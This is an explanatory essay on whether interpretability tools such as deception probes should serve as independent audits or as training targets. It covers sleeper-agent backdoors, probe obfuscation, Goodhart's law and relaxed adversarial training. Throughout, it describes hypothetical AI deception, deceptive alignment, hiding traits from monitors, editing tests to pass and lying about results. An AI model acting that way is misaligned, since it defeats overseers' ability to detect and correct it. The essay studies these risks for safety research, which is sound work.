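# Transparency tools in AI safety: independent check or training target

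## Two uses for a tool that reads a model's internals

A transparency tool, or interpretability tool, is any method of reading an AI model's internals, meaning the numbers inside it rather than the text it writes or the actions it takes. Developers can make the tool's readings part of training, so that the model learns to produce readings that score well, or they can keep the tool out of training and use it afterwards to judge the result. Researchers in AI safety disagree about which is wiser. Training on a tool that detects lying from a model's internals may stop the tool from working, even though it seems an obvious way to use it.

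Researchers want to read models' internals because developers design only the training process. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases nobody understands the mechanisms behind the capabilities this process produces. Testing behaviour has limits, since a model might deceive its users, or deliberately underperform during a test, without its outputs revealing it. Sharkey and colleagues expect this to matter more where training gives models a reason to fake whatever the test measures.

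### Loss, reward and gradient descent

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how bad the model's output is. In the first and longest phase, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of an existing text, and the loss is high when it gave the true next token a low probability. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increases. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this on the next batch of text. This method, called gradient descent, makes whatever small changes lower the loss from the current weights, whether the loss falls for good or bad reasons.

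Many tasks have no true next token to compare with, so developers use reinforcement learning. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, such as repairing a program, and a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse-than-average attempts less likely. Training uses only this number from the grader, so the grader can be anything that produces a number, including a person, a set of software tests, another model or a transparency tool.

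### Activations and probes

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes at each layer for a particular input. A language model computes a list of several thousand activations for every token at every layer, and each list depends on the text that came before. If the model computes whether a statement is true or whether a request is dangerous, those lists should contain some trace of that.

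A probe is a small classifier that looks for such a trace. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts how probes began as a diagnostic, a way to find out what information sits where in a frozen model, and how researchers later turned them into safety monitors. The standard recipe, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, take as their baseline, needs a labelled dataset and a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. Write h for the list of activations at a token. The regression learns a second list w of the same length, and a constant b, and computes

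s = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The first line multiplies each activation by its entry in w and adds everything up. The second converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b, without changing the model, so that p is near 1 on examples with the concept and near 0 on examples without it.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) describes a simple deception probe. Anthropic had built "sleeper agent" models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gave 2024. To make the probe, the researchers paired the question of whether the model is a helpful AI with two answers, using "no" as the positive example and "yes" as the negative one. Neither text mentions code or dates. They ran both texts through the model, recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token, and subtracted the "yes" activations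 from the "no" activations to get w.

Suppose the layer had only three activations per token, with values (2, 0, 1) for "no" and (0, 1, 1) for "yes". Then w is (2, −1, 0). A new prompt with activations (3, 1, 5) scores 6 − 1 + 0 = 5, and one with (0, 2, 4) scores −2. With a threshold of zero, the probe flags the first prompt and passes the second.

On the real model, the two-sentence probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing gets 50%. The result is less impressive given that the best of 1,000 random directions tried in place of w reached 95.3%. The researchers suspected that planting the bad behaviour had made it unusually prominent in the activations. They left open whether deception would be as easy to detect in a model that came to deceive on its own.

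Later probes are larger and have had harder tests. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained theirs on up to about 153,000 transcripts and let them read many layers and tokens at once, though the output is still one number between 0 and 1. They set aside the question of what counts as deception, which usually depends on intent, and train their probes to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation states it plainly, the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone, or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. In one experiment, two models each deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. The transcripts have the same structure, so nobody could tell them apart by reading, but the probe separated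 them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

Someone has to choose a threshold before a probe's score can be used to decide whether to flag a text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set theirs so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation transcripts. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test set. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful passages.

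Probes are also limited because they find correlations. As Sharkey and colleagues explain, the activations that a probe picks up may play no part in producing the behaviour. A developer who trains on the probe could then change its reading without changing the behaviour.

### The two uses written out

Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(θ) for its loss on the ordinary task, and T(θ) for the tool's penalty. T might be the average score that a deception probe gives the model over a fixed set of conversations. The tool is a training target when the developer solves

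minimise L(θ) + λ·T(θ), with λ greater than zero.

It is an independent check when the developer solves

minimise L(θ), and then accepts the model only if T(θ) < τ.

λ sets the trade-off in training between task performance and a better reading, and τ is the pass mark. If training uses a reward instead of a loss, the target version maximises the reward minus λ·T. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compares the same two procedures, as a penalty term and as a test that the developer runs only at the end.

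Training can lower T by making the model more honest or by shifting its activations so that the probe no longer registers the dishonesty, which is called obfuscation. Both lower the penalty by the same amount, so the outcome depends on which change is easier to reach from the current weights and harms task performance less. A tool whose readings stay accurate under this pressure is robust to training. When the tool serves only as a check, T is measured after the minimisation ends. The probe may still be wrong for other reasons, but training did not optimise the model to mislead it.

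### Goodhart's law and the test set

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general form of this worry in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" (as quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces how Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern turned this remark into the popular version, that a measure stops being a good one once people target it.

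Machine learning practitioners routinely guard against this by splitting their data into a training set and a test set. "Anything goes on the training set," writes Moritz Hardt in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (2025), while the test set is for ranking the models. Suppose a classifier learns from 10,000 labelled photographs. Its score on those photographs is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones, because it may have memorised them. Its score on another 1,000 that it never saw is a better estimate. If the developer adds the 1,000 to the training set, the score on them goes up but no longer estimates performance on new photographs, because they are no longer independent of the model. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, makes that independence the condition for trusting a test score.

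A transparency tool used as a check is a test set in this sense, and one used as a training target is part of the training set. A spoiled tool may be harder to replace than a spoiled test set, though, because a developer can collect more photographs but may struggle to find a second tool whose errors are unrelated to the first one's.

*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law, after work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each has a plain counterpart for a deception probe:

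- Regressional: the probe matches deception imperfectly, so a very low score is partly honesty and partly measurement error in the model's favour.
- Extremal: training pushes the activations into regions unlike anything in the probe's labelled examples, where its score means little.
- Causal: the probe has latched on to something that merely accompanies lying, an evasive tone perhaps, and training removes the tone.
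- Adversarial: the model itself works to manage the reading.

The adversarial mechanism needs a capable model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training optimizes heavily for a learned grader's score. It left this mechanism out of its analysis because the models of the time were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for models capable of them.

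### From gradients to discarded models

Real procedures differ in what passes from the tool to the model, and they do not divide neatly into two uses. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, lists several in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). Developers can put a probe's score in the loss and differentiate through it, add the score to the reward without any gradient through the probe, or alter the activations themselves during training. They can also regularly refit the probe while doing any of these. Discarding a model after it fails an audit is at the far end of the same range.

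| Procedure | What passes from tool to model |
|---|---|
| Differentiate through the score | The direction w, at every token the probe reads |
| Score as reward, no gradient | One number per attempt |
| Alter activations during training | One direction, which the developer fixes in advance; no verdict on the model |
| Any of these, with refitting | A fresh direction or scoring rule at each refit |
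| Discard after a failed audit | One pass or fail per finished model, and only through the developer's choice |

Differentiating the probe's score, s, gives the training program the most information. The derivative of s with respect to the activations is w, so the gradient gives the exact direction to move the activations to lower the score, without trial and error to learn what the probe responds to.

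When a probe's score is used as a reward, it goes into the grade for the model's attempt, and that grade shows only whether the attempt did better or worse than the others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains that ordinary training computes a loss on every token, while a reward is a single number, often just success or failure, at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that supervised training provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while the usual kind of reinforcement learning provides about one bit per attempt. A run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each therefore provides around 320,000 bits.

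That is not much information, but a probe doesn't contain much either. A list w with 5,000 entries at 16 bits each takes up 80,000 bits. So with a narrow channel, training takes longer to find a probe's blind spots, but it could still find them over a long run. The amount of information also may not be the best guide to the damage. One commenter on Nanda's post expected rewards to be worse than gradients, because a gradient through one probe would probably defeat only that probe, while a model that learned by trial to avoid detection might learn something that also works against other probes. Nanda replied that nobody knows how easily probes break and that he would rather run the experiments.

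It also matters which model's activations the tool reads. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probe scores as a reward to make a model correct its own false claims, but ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could therefore affect its score only through the text it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. Ordinary reward models, which developers train to predict human ratings, work similarly. In his reply to the commenter, Nanda noted that a reward model with a linear final step is basically a probe on its own last layer.

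A developer can instead alter the activations throughout training, either by removing a direction that represents an unwanted concept or by adding a fixed "steering vector". For a direction w of length 1, removal replaces each activation vector h with h − (w · h)w. Gradient descent then lowers the task loss with the edit in place, without rewarding the model for a good reading. The weights still adapt to the edit, and they could come to represent the same concept along another direction.

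Training against a frozen probe can succeed by moving the concept away from one particular w, and a new probe, fitted afterwards, might find it again. If the developer refits the probe every 100 steps, as in Nanda's example, moving the concept lowers the penalty only until the next refit. Training can then achieve a lasting reduction only by removing the concept or by encoding it so that no probe of that type can read it. Nanda worries more about refitting than about a frozen probe because of the second possibility.

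A developer who audits finished models and discards the failures passes far less information from the tool to the model. Ten pass-or-fail audits yield at most ten bits, none of which reaches the weights through a gradient. But by Hardt's standard, a model starts to depend on a test when a team changes the model in response to its score. A developer who studies a failed reading and redesigns the training run around it passes on much more than one bit. Such leakage has been mild in ordinary machine learning. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) examined more than one hundred competitions in which teams repeatedly checked their progress against the same hidden data. It compared those rankings with a final test on data used only once and found little evidence of serious overfitting.

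### A safer model or better knowledge

People who disagree about these procedures are often answering different questions. Some are asking which use of the tool produces a safer model, and others which use makes the developer better able to tell whether the model is safe. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should train on some measures of good behaviour and hold others back, and that what they hold back determines how well they can assess the result.

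The two questions can have different answers even in a simple mathematical model. Majka and El-Mhamdi write a measure M as the sum of the real goal G and a discrepancy ξ, and ask what happens to G as the minimum M required for selection rises. Let G be honesty and M the reading of an honesty probe. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more than ξ, honesty keeps rising with the reading. When the two are independent and G has four times the variance of ξ, honesty averages about four fifths of the required reading, however high that requirement is. But among the models that pass, the correlation between reading and honesty falls towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart, because the selected models are more honest even though the probe can hardly rank them any more. In another of their examples, the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are not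 especially rare, and large errors tend to occur where G is low. Honesty then falls to its minimum as the reading rises.

A developer cannot use their model to determine which case a real probe is in. The model treats optimisation as picking high scorers from a fixed population with no adversary, whereas gradient descent can change the relation between M and G during training. The model does show that a measure can lose its value as evidence while the thing it measures improves.

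Suppose two developers have the same deception probe. One trains on it, and the probe gives the finished model a score of 0.02. The other keeps it out of training, and the finished model scores 0.30. The first model may well be more honest, but training aimed for a low score, and the model could have reached it either by being honest or by hiding its deception from the probe. The second developer's result is worse but more reliable, and that model still needs fixing.

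## The case for keeping the tools out of training

In November 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote up the opinions of Chris Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI called Clarity. Olah had given him four ways in which transparency tools could help make AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human breadth of ability) safe. Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, lists them in Olah's order of importance:

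1. Auditing. Before deployment, developers examine a model with all the tools they have and check that it learned the right thing.
2. Deliberate design. Researchers who understand why a model works can improve it on purpose, instead of trying many techniques and keeping whatever scores well. Olah also expected a change in attitude. People who have only ever seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one, but once they have seen an engineer analyse a bridge, they notice when nobody has.
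3. Feedback on process. Developers put the tool's reading into the loss or the reward, so that training acts on how the model reached its answer as well as on the answer. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work.
4. Microscope AI. Developers train a model only to predict data, never let it act in the world, and use the tools to extract what it has learned. Olah thought such systems would probably lose out to AI that acts for itself.

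Olah therefore ranked the independent check above the training target. However, Hubinger describes process feedback as something developers could use in addition to a final audit, and does not report that Olah wanted them to give up one to protect the other. The feedback could steer training away from models that nobody can interpret, but it risks producing a model that only looks transparent.

Olah and his co-authors had already raised that risk in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which Hubinger quotes. The paper suggested that human feedback on a model's decision-making could train models to do the right thing for the right reasons. It added that this means optimising the model to look right in the interface, and "if we aren't careful, this may lead to the model fooling us". Hubinger warns that his post is his own interpretation of Olah, but Olah commented that it was "a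 pretty accurate description of my present views". In 2019, then, Olah was cautious about training on the tools but not opposed to it.

### The mulligan

Hubinger summarizes the first benefit of interpretability as giving developers a mulligan, a golfer's term for a free second try after a bad shot. If an audit shows that the model has learned something dangerous, they throw it away and train another. They lose a training run, but the dangerous model is never released.

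The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment* (2020) gives an example of a fault that an independent check could catch. Hubinger imagines a model that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The model may learn to head for exits or for green arrows, and both goals produce the same moves in training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, a model that learned to seek arrows will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. A developer who could read the goal from the model's internals would find the fault without having to think of testing the model on such a maze.

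The mulligan works only if the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model that merely knew developers might inspect it could adopt a simple strategy, such as rarely thinking about deception. Keeping a tool out of training stops gradient descent from optimising against it, but does not stop a model from planning for inspection. This is one reason to start auditing early. Ideally, Hubinger would have developers audit continually as they build more capable systems. Olah's team was already practising with an "auditing game", in which one researcher plants a fault in a network for another to find.

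### Traits that behaviour does not show

The case for keeping transparency tools out of training starts from the claim that some unwanted traits do not show in a model's behaviour during testing. Hubinger's main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model that understands it is being trained behaves well so that training will not change its goals. If the model can detect when it is being tested, more behavioural tests will not expose the deception.

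Hubinger explains this with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. Suppose God selects people by how closely they follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same aims as God, Martin Luther because he has decided to study it and do what it says, and Blaise Pascal because he wants to go to heaven. All three behave the same way, so a judge who sees only their behavior cannot tell them apart. Hubinger expects the Pascals to be the most common, since a person with almost any private goal has Pascal's reason to obey.

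That argument is theoretical. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger acknowledged that there were no examples of a model behaving like this. He did not think researchers could afford to wait for one, because if a model is good at deception, they may learn of it only after deploying the model everywhere. The evidence had grown by 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that many experiments had shown models lying after somewhat artificial training. He still knew of no evidence that a model had, in more natural conditions, developed a general tendency to deceive people to gain power.

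The case for keeping transparency tools out of training requires only that a model's behaviour be poor evidence of whether it is deceitful, however common deceitful models are. Amodei compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceitful with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how a deceptive model could cause harm. The model becomes deceptively misaligned, its evaluators miss this because it deceives them, and after deployment it does damage, for instance by poisoning the training data of later models. A lie detector could break this sequence by catching the model's lies to its evaluators.

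Transparency tools can only help if they reveal what a model's behaviour conceals, and Olah was more optimistic than many others in AI safety that they could. He thought researchers could translate a neural network into code that people can read, even if the code was as long as the core of the Linux operating system. Gabriel Goh, a member of his team, explained in the comments that a faithful translation should be able to replace the original network without changing the final accuracy. Olah also expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved to about human level, and then to start becoming alien.

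Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, reviewed the post about a year later and was less convinced. Olah's team had by then published findings about the internals of image-recognition networks, but it had inspected weights and neurons by hand, and Filan did not expect that to scale. Researchers have since automated much of the work. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features (combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts) in a medium-sized commercial model, and he believes even a small model may contain a billion or more.

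Partial coverage is a particular problem for an audit. Hubinger distinguishes "best-case" transparency, which means understanding some chosen part of a model, from "worst-case" transparency, which means establishing whether something exists anywhere in it. An auditor looking for deception needs worst-case transparency, because the deception could be in a part nobody understands or in how several well-understood parts interact.

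### Removing a trait or hiding it

Hubinger gives the example of a tool that correctly shows that a model cares about gold coins. If the developer adds a penalty to the loss that disappears once the tool no longer detects this interest, training may remove the interest or merely hide it from the tool. Only a tool that was robust to training would rule out the hiding, and Hubinger wrote in 2022 that progress on such tools was essentially nonexistent, even for best-case properties.

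Even if removal is the likelier outcome, the developer cannot use the tool to confirm it, and the case for an independent check rests on that. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the developer loses:

odds of honesty after a clean reading = odds before × P(clean | honest) / P(clean | deceptive)

If one training run in five produced a deceptive model, 1,000 runs would produce about 800 honest models and 200 deceptive ones. A tool kept out of training might give a clean reading to 95% of the honest models and 10% of the deceptive ones, so 760 honest models and 20 deceptive ones would pass. A clean reading would therefore raise the odds of honesty by a factor of 9.5, from 4:1 to 38:1, and about 2.6% of the models that passed would be deceptive.

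If the developer trains on the tool until every model gets a clean reading, both probabilities in the fraction are 1, so a clean reading doesn't change the odds. The developer sees 1,000 clean readings whether training made three quarters of the 200 deceptive models honest, which leaves 5% of the 1,000 deceptive, or only taught them to hide, which leaves 20%.

Training on the tool might still have been the better choice. If it made 190 of the 200 deceptive models honest, only 1% of all the models would be deceptive, a smaller share than among those that passed the audit in the first case. But the developer would need evidence from outside the tool to know this.

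Hubinger applies the same reasoning to a less direct case. If developers found deception by chance and changed the training process to avoid it, they would have "no reason to believe it was actually gone rather than just made undetectable". His warning therefore also covers developers who keep the tool out of the loss but adjust the training and try again when it detects deception, although the risk should be smaller there.

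### Interpretability as the test set

Dario Amodei made the best-known statement of this position on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*, 2024). He was discussing the stage at which Anthropic would treat a model itself, as well as its users, as a possible source of danger. Developers could connect their interpretability tools to the model, he said, "but then you've lost it as a reliable indicator of the model state". He wanted to keep interpretability as a test set, separate from training. He said interpretability could also become unreliable in other ways, such as a model breaking into the computers that inspect it and reading the inspection code, but he considered these exotic.

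In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei compares the usual methods for making models behave well to a training set, and interpretability to a test set. The usual methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer, and constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on written principles. These methods might teach a model to appear aligned without being so. Interpretability offers an independent check, because training has not contaminated it. Amodei concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on what the tools report, because this destroys the check's independence. He also thinks they should avoid consulting the tools too often during one production run to decide how to change the training, because this leaks the same information, though much more slowly.

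The footnote qualifies a more ambitious comparison in the main text. Amodei hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which developers would use as a doctor does, scanning the patient, prescribing a drug and scanning again to check progress. Each treatment based on a scan passes some information about the scanner to the model. He proposes rationing the scans but doesn't say how many are too many. Repeated testing has leaked surprisingly little in machine learning competitions, but those competitions didn't involve models that might have their own reasons to fool the test.

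The comparison with a test set is also limited, because keeping a transparency tool out of training makes it independent but does not provide a margin of error. Statisticians can calculate one for a test set of photographs because the photographs are a random sample. If a classifier labels 90% of 1,000 new photographs correctly, its true accuracy is probably within about two percentage points of that.

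Amodei thanks Olah, his Anthropic co-founder, for feedback on drafts of the essay, but that does not mean Olah agrees with the footnote.

A stricter version of the advice is known as "the most forbidden technique", which is also the title of a March 2025 essay by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Neel Nanda reports in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that many people in AI safety seem to apply the phrase to any use of interpretability in training. Amodei recommends hesitation rather than a ban, and only for official, high-stakes production models. A researcher who trains a small model against a probe to see what happens would violate the stricter version but not Amodei's.

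Nanda guesses that people oppose even the research because they think it could lead large labs to adopt the technique, which they believe would probably be harmful. He does not expect adoption soon, because labs would have to change highly optimised training systems, and he thinks they would do so only for a large gain. One commenter disagreed, estimating that the changes would take a few days at most. If so, the engineering effort would do little to keep the technique out of production models, and more would depend on whether labs choose to avoid it.

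### A detector that training never touched

Nanda's main objection is that all training optimises a model to score well on an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. By current convention, developers may optimise a model's behaviour this way but should not optimise its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before an answer), and hardly anyone optimises its internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He thinks whether the two should be treated differently depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

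One commenter on his post defends the distinction, arguing that the important thing is to have a held-out detector, meaning a way of spotting bad behaviour that training has not optimised against. A developer who trains on behaviour can still look at what caused that behaviour.

Suppose a coding model has learned to pass software tests by editing the tests. The developer penalises every edit that the grader notices, and the visible cheating stops. The model may have become honest, or it may have found a kind of cheating that the grader misses. To find out, the developer can read its chain of thought for plans to cheat. If training has also penalised suspicious reasoning, the developer can examine the activations that produced both the reasoning and the code. But if training has penalised suspicious activations too, the developer has no earlier stage of the model left to examine, and the model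 could still be cheating even if its code, reasoning and activations all look clean.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, because the rule no longer depends on internals being inherently special. Under the rule, developers should keep at least one level out of the training target, and internals are the natural choice because everything the model writes comes from them. Training on behaviour also changes the internals, but it changes them to improve the behaviour, and no part of the loss rewards a misleading reading.

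Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many different things, and that interpretability consists of many techniques that can fail separately. If training defeats linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and if it defeats all probes, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. Training against a probe for one concept may also leave probes for other concepts intact. On this view, a developer could train on one tool and keep another as an independent check.

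If a model has been trained against one tool, whether another can still serve as a check depends on how far the damage spreads. Looking at a model's internals as well as its behaviour gives a developer new information, because many different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. But switching from a linear probe to an activation oracle only gives a new reading of the same activations. If training has rotated a concept away from the direction the probe reads, the oracle may well find it. If training has scrambled the concept more thoroughly, both tools could miss it. Nanda says he does not know whether training against a probe would break activation oracles.

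A developer could also study the training process itself. In Hubinger's tech tree, the best protection against training that games a tool is to understand the changes that gradient descent makes as it makes them. A researcher who knew why a weight had changed could tell whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool. In 2019, Olah's team was working on a related technique, model diffing, which compares two models and identifies the high-level concepts on which they differ. A developer might use it to compare a model with a copy saved before training on the tool began. Both methods still require tools that can recognise a hidden concept, and Hubinger thought the study of training was less advanced than the study of finished models.

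The commenter who argued for a held-out detector was also worried that labs put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Labs tend to assume that a training method does not cause obfuscation until someone shows that it does. The commenter expects labs to train on an internal detector if doing so seems to cure reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in a task instead of doing it, even if nobody has a second detector they trust.

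Nanda thinks other researchers could easily test such a method for obfuscation, but he doesn't think finding it would settle the matter. Critics would also have to show either that the method had failed at its purpose and merely broken the evaluations, or that the tool it broke was useful and important. The second was easier to show for chain of thought, which anyone can read and is plainly useful. He says nobody has really shown yet that model internals are useful for anything important, apart from probes that detect misuse.

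## The case for training on an overseer's judgement of the internals

The case for a final audit assumes that a developer can inspect a finished model and learn whether it is deceptive. Evan Hubinger, who supplied several of the arguments for auditing, doubts this. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he considers a plan in which developers train a model by reinforcement learning and inspect it with transparency tools before release. He thinks the inspection could well catch a model that had learned the wrong goal without being deceptive, like the maze-solver that follows green arrows, but would probably miss a deceptive model, which would be trying to trick the tools. He therefore thinks the checks probably have to be part of training, where they could stop deception from developing.

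The best-known proposal of this kind is relaxed adversarial training. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had the original idea. Hubinger worked with him there and then developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The proposal is an ambitious form of process feedback, which Olah ranked below auditing.

### Why testing behaviour is not enough

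Christiano and Hubinger ask only that a model never behave unacceptably. It can still make honest mistakes or do nothing of interest. They want a standard of acceptability strict enough that developers would be happy with any model that always met it and did well on average, but meeting it shouldn't make a hard training problem much harder.

Good behaviour during training is weak evidence that a model meets such a standard. Suppose the model has some fixed but unknown chance of behaving unacceptably at each step, and it gets through n training steps without doing so. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, then over m steps of real use

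P(at least one failure) = m / (m + n + 1)

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of a failure is about 0.1% in the next 1,000 steps but about 50% in the next million. The formula also assumes that real use is exactly like training, but a deceptive model would be searching for differences between the two.

Developers can look for failures more actively with adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour. This fails when the adversary cannot produce an input that would trigger the misbehaviour. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication, but finding them is so hard that nobody had published them when Hubinger wrote. A model that misbehaved only on seeing the factors would pass every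 test, and could act against its users once somebody published them. The date is a simpler trigger of the same type, and Anthropic later trained a date trigger into its sleeper agents.

### Descriptions instead of inputs

Christiano's solution is to let the adversary describe a kind of input, which he calls a pseudo-input, instead of producing an example. For example, the adversary can write "the prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. Nobody can run the model on a description, so someone has to work out from the model's internals how it would behave on inputs that fit. Hubinger gives this job to an overseer, a person with transparency tools and help from a copy of the model. A person and model paired this way can also act as the adversary.

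A round of training then goes as follows:

1. The adversary examines the model and describes a kind of input on which it seems likely to behave unacceptably.
2. The overseer estimates how often such inputs will turn up in real use.
3. The overseer uses the transparency tools to estimate how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on one of them.
4. The training program multiplies the two estimates and adds the result, as a penalty, to the loss on the model's ordinary task.
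5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and the adversary looks for the worst description of the new model.

The procedure rests on an approximation:

P(C(M, x) | x ~ deploy) ≈ max over α of [ P(α(x) | x ~ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ~ deploy) ]

M is the model and x is an input. x ~ deploy means that x comes from the inputs the model will meet in real use, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. α is a pseudo-input, a description that is true or false of any given x, and the maximum is over all the descriptions the adversary may propose. The left side is the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use, which is what developers care about. The right side takes the worst single description and multiplies how common matching inputs are by how badly the model does on them.

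The penalty replaces the true probabilities with the overseer's estimates, written P_M, and the worst possible description with the one the adversary actually found, written Adv(M):

L_M = P_M(Adv(M)(x) | x ~ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ~ deploy)

Suppose a coding model has two faults. About 2% of requests will concern payment software, and the model plants a security hole in 30% of those. Another 0.1% will mention an audit, and on those it always lies about its test results. If no request does both, the true probability of unacceptable behaviour is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.007. The payment description gives 0.006 and the audit description gives 0.001, so the adversary should propose the payment description, and the penalty is 0.006. If training then cuts the rate of security holes from 30% to 3%, the figure for the payment description falls to 0.0006. The adversary should then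 switch to the audit description, which is now the worse of the two at 0.001.

The approximation was slightly low because each product counts only the failures that fit one description. It is exact when the worst description covers every failure, a condition that a commenter on the post worked out, correcting Hubinger's narrower one. The adversary could always propose such a description, "any input on which the model misbehaves", but that would leave all the work to the overseer. Hubinger prefers a separate adversary partly because a specific description is easier for the overseer to check.

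The example also shows a weakness in the proposal. The penalty falls from 0.006 to 0.0006 if the model plants fewer security holes, but it falls just as much if the model plants as many as before and the overseer now estimates 3%.

Hubinger partly protects against this by having the overseer start out uncertain about every model. The overseer becomes confident that a model is acceptable only if it is transparent enough that any problem would have been visible. A model with scrambled internals should therefore keep a high penalty. An ordinary deception probe has no such default, and may give an unfamiliar pattern of activations the same low score as an honest one. The drawback is that the approach works only if some capable model is transparent enough to earn the overseer's confidence and training can find it. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition.

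### Steering training away from deception

No overseer could judge every possible model correctly. But gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* requires oversight to work only on the models that training might pass through. If the overseer can stop each of these from turning deceptive, it will never have to examine a sophisticated deceiver. Neel Nanda has described the intuition behind this argument, which is that a sophisticated deceiver might well fool the transparency tool, but training can only produce one by first producing an unsophisticated deceiver, which the tool would catch.

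In Hubinger's example, a model needs at least 1,000 training steps before it could deceive an overseer who relies on an earlier, trusted copy of the model. Developers save the model at every step, and after 999 steps the overseer inspects the latest version. If something is wrong, the overseer checks a version from halfway back, then keeps halving the interval until they find the step where the fault appeared, which takes about ten inspections. The developers then retrain from just before that step. Retraining could still hide the fault instead of removing it, but at least the models being inspected cannot yet deceive the overseer.

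Intermittent oversight uses the transparency tool for a series of checks, with no penalty in the loss. Hubinger compares it with relaxed adversarial training, which trains on the overseer's judgement. Under intermittent oversight, a model could become deceptive between two inspections and start to obfuscate before the next one. Relaxed adversarial training could avoid this by providing "a consistent gradient away from deception" throughout training.

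Hubinger also gives a more practical reason for training on the signal. If ordinary training tends to produce models too opaque to pass any serious inspection, developers who only inspect will discard one model after another. A penalty pushes the model towards passing, so it could make a safe model affordable, though it might also take much more of the overseer's time. The overall benefit depends on whether training on the overseer's judgement makes models more transparent or less, which Hubinger left open.

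Christiano argued in 2018 that transparency tools might find dangerous faults more easily than ordinary ones. He reasoned that a dangerous failure requires the model to apply its intelligence to something harmful, and that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part does something during training. The machinery behind such a failure should therefore already be running on training data, even if it does no harm there. Developers could then look for it by examining the model on real examples, without analysing everything the model might do.

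However, Christiano was wary of training on what the tools found. He warned that many rounds of selection might leave only the failures that people could not understand. He would train this way only if he had great faith in the tools. He thought a team with any doubts about them should treat a single potentially catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

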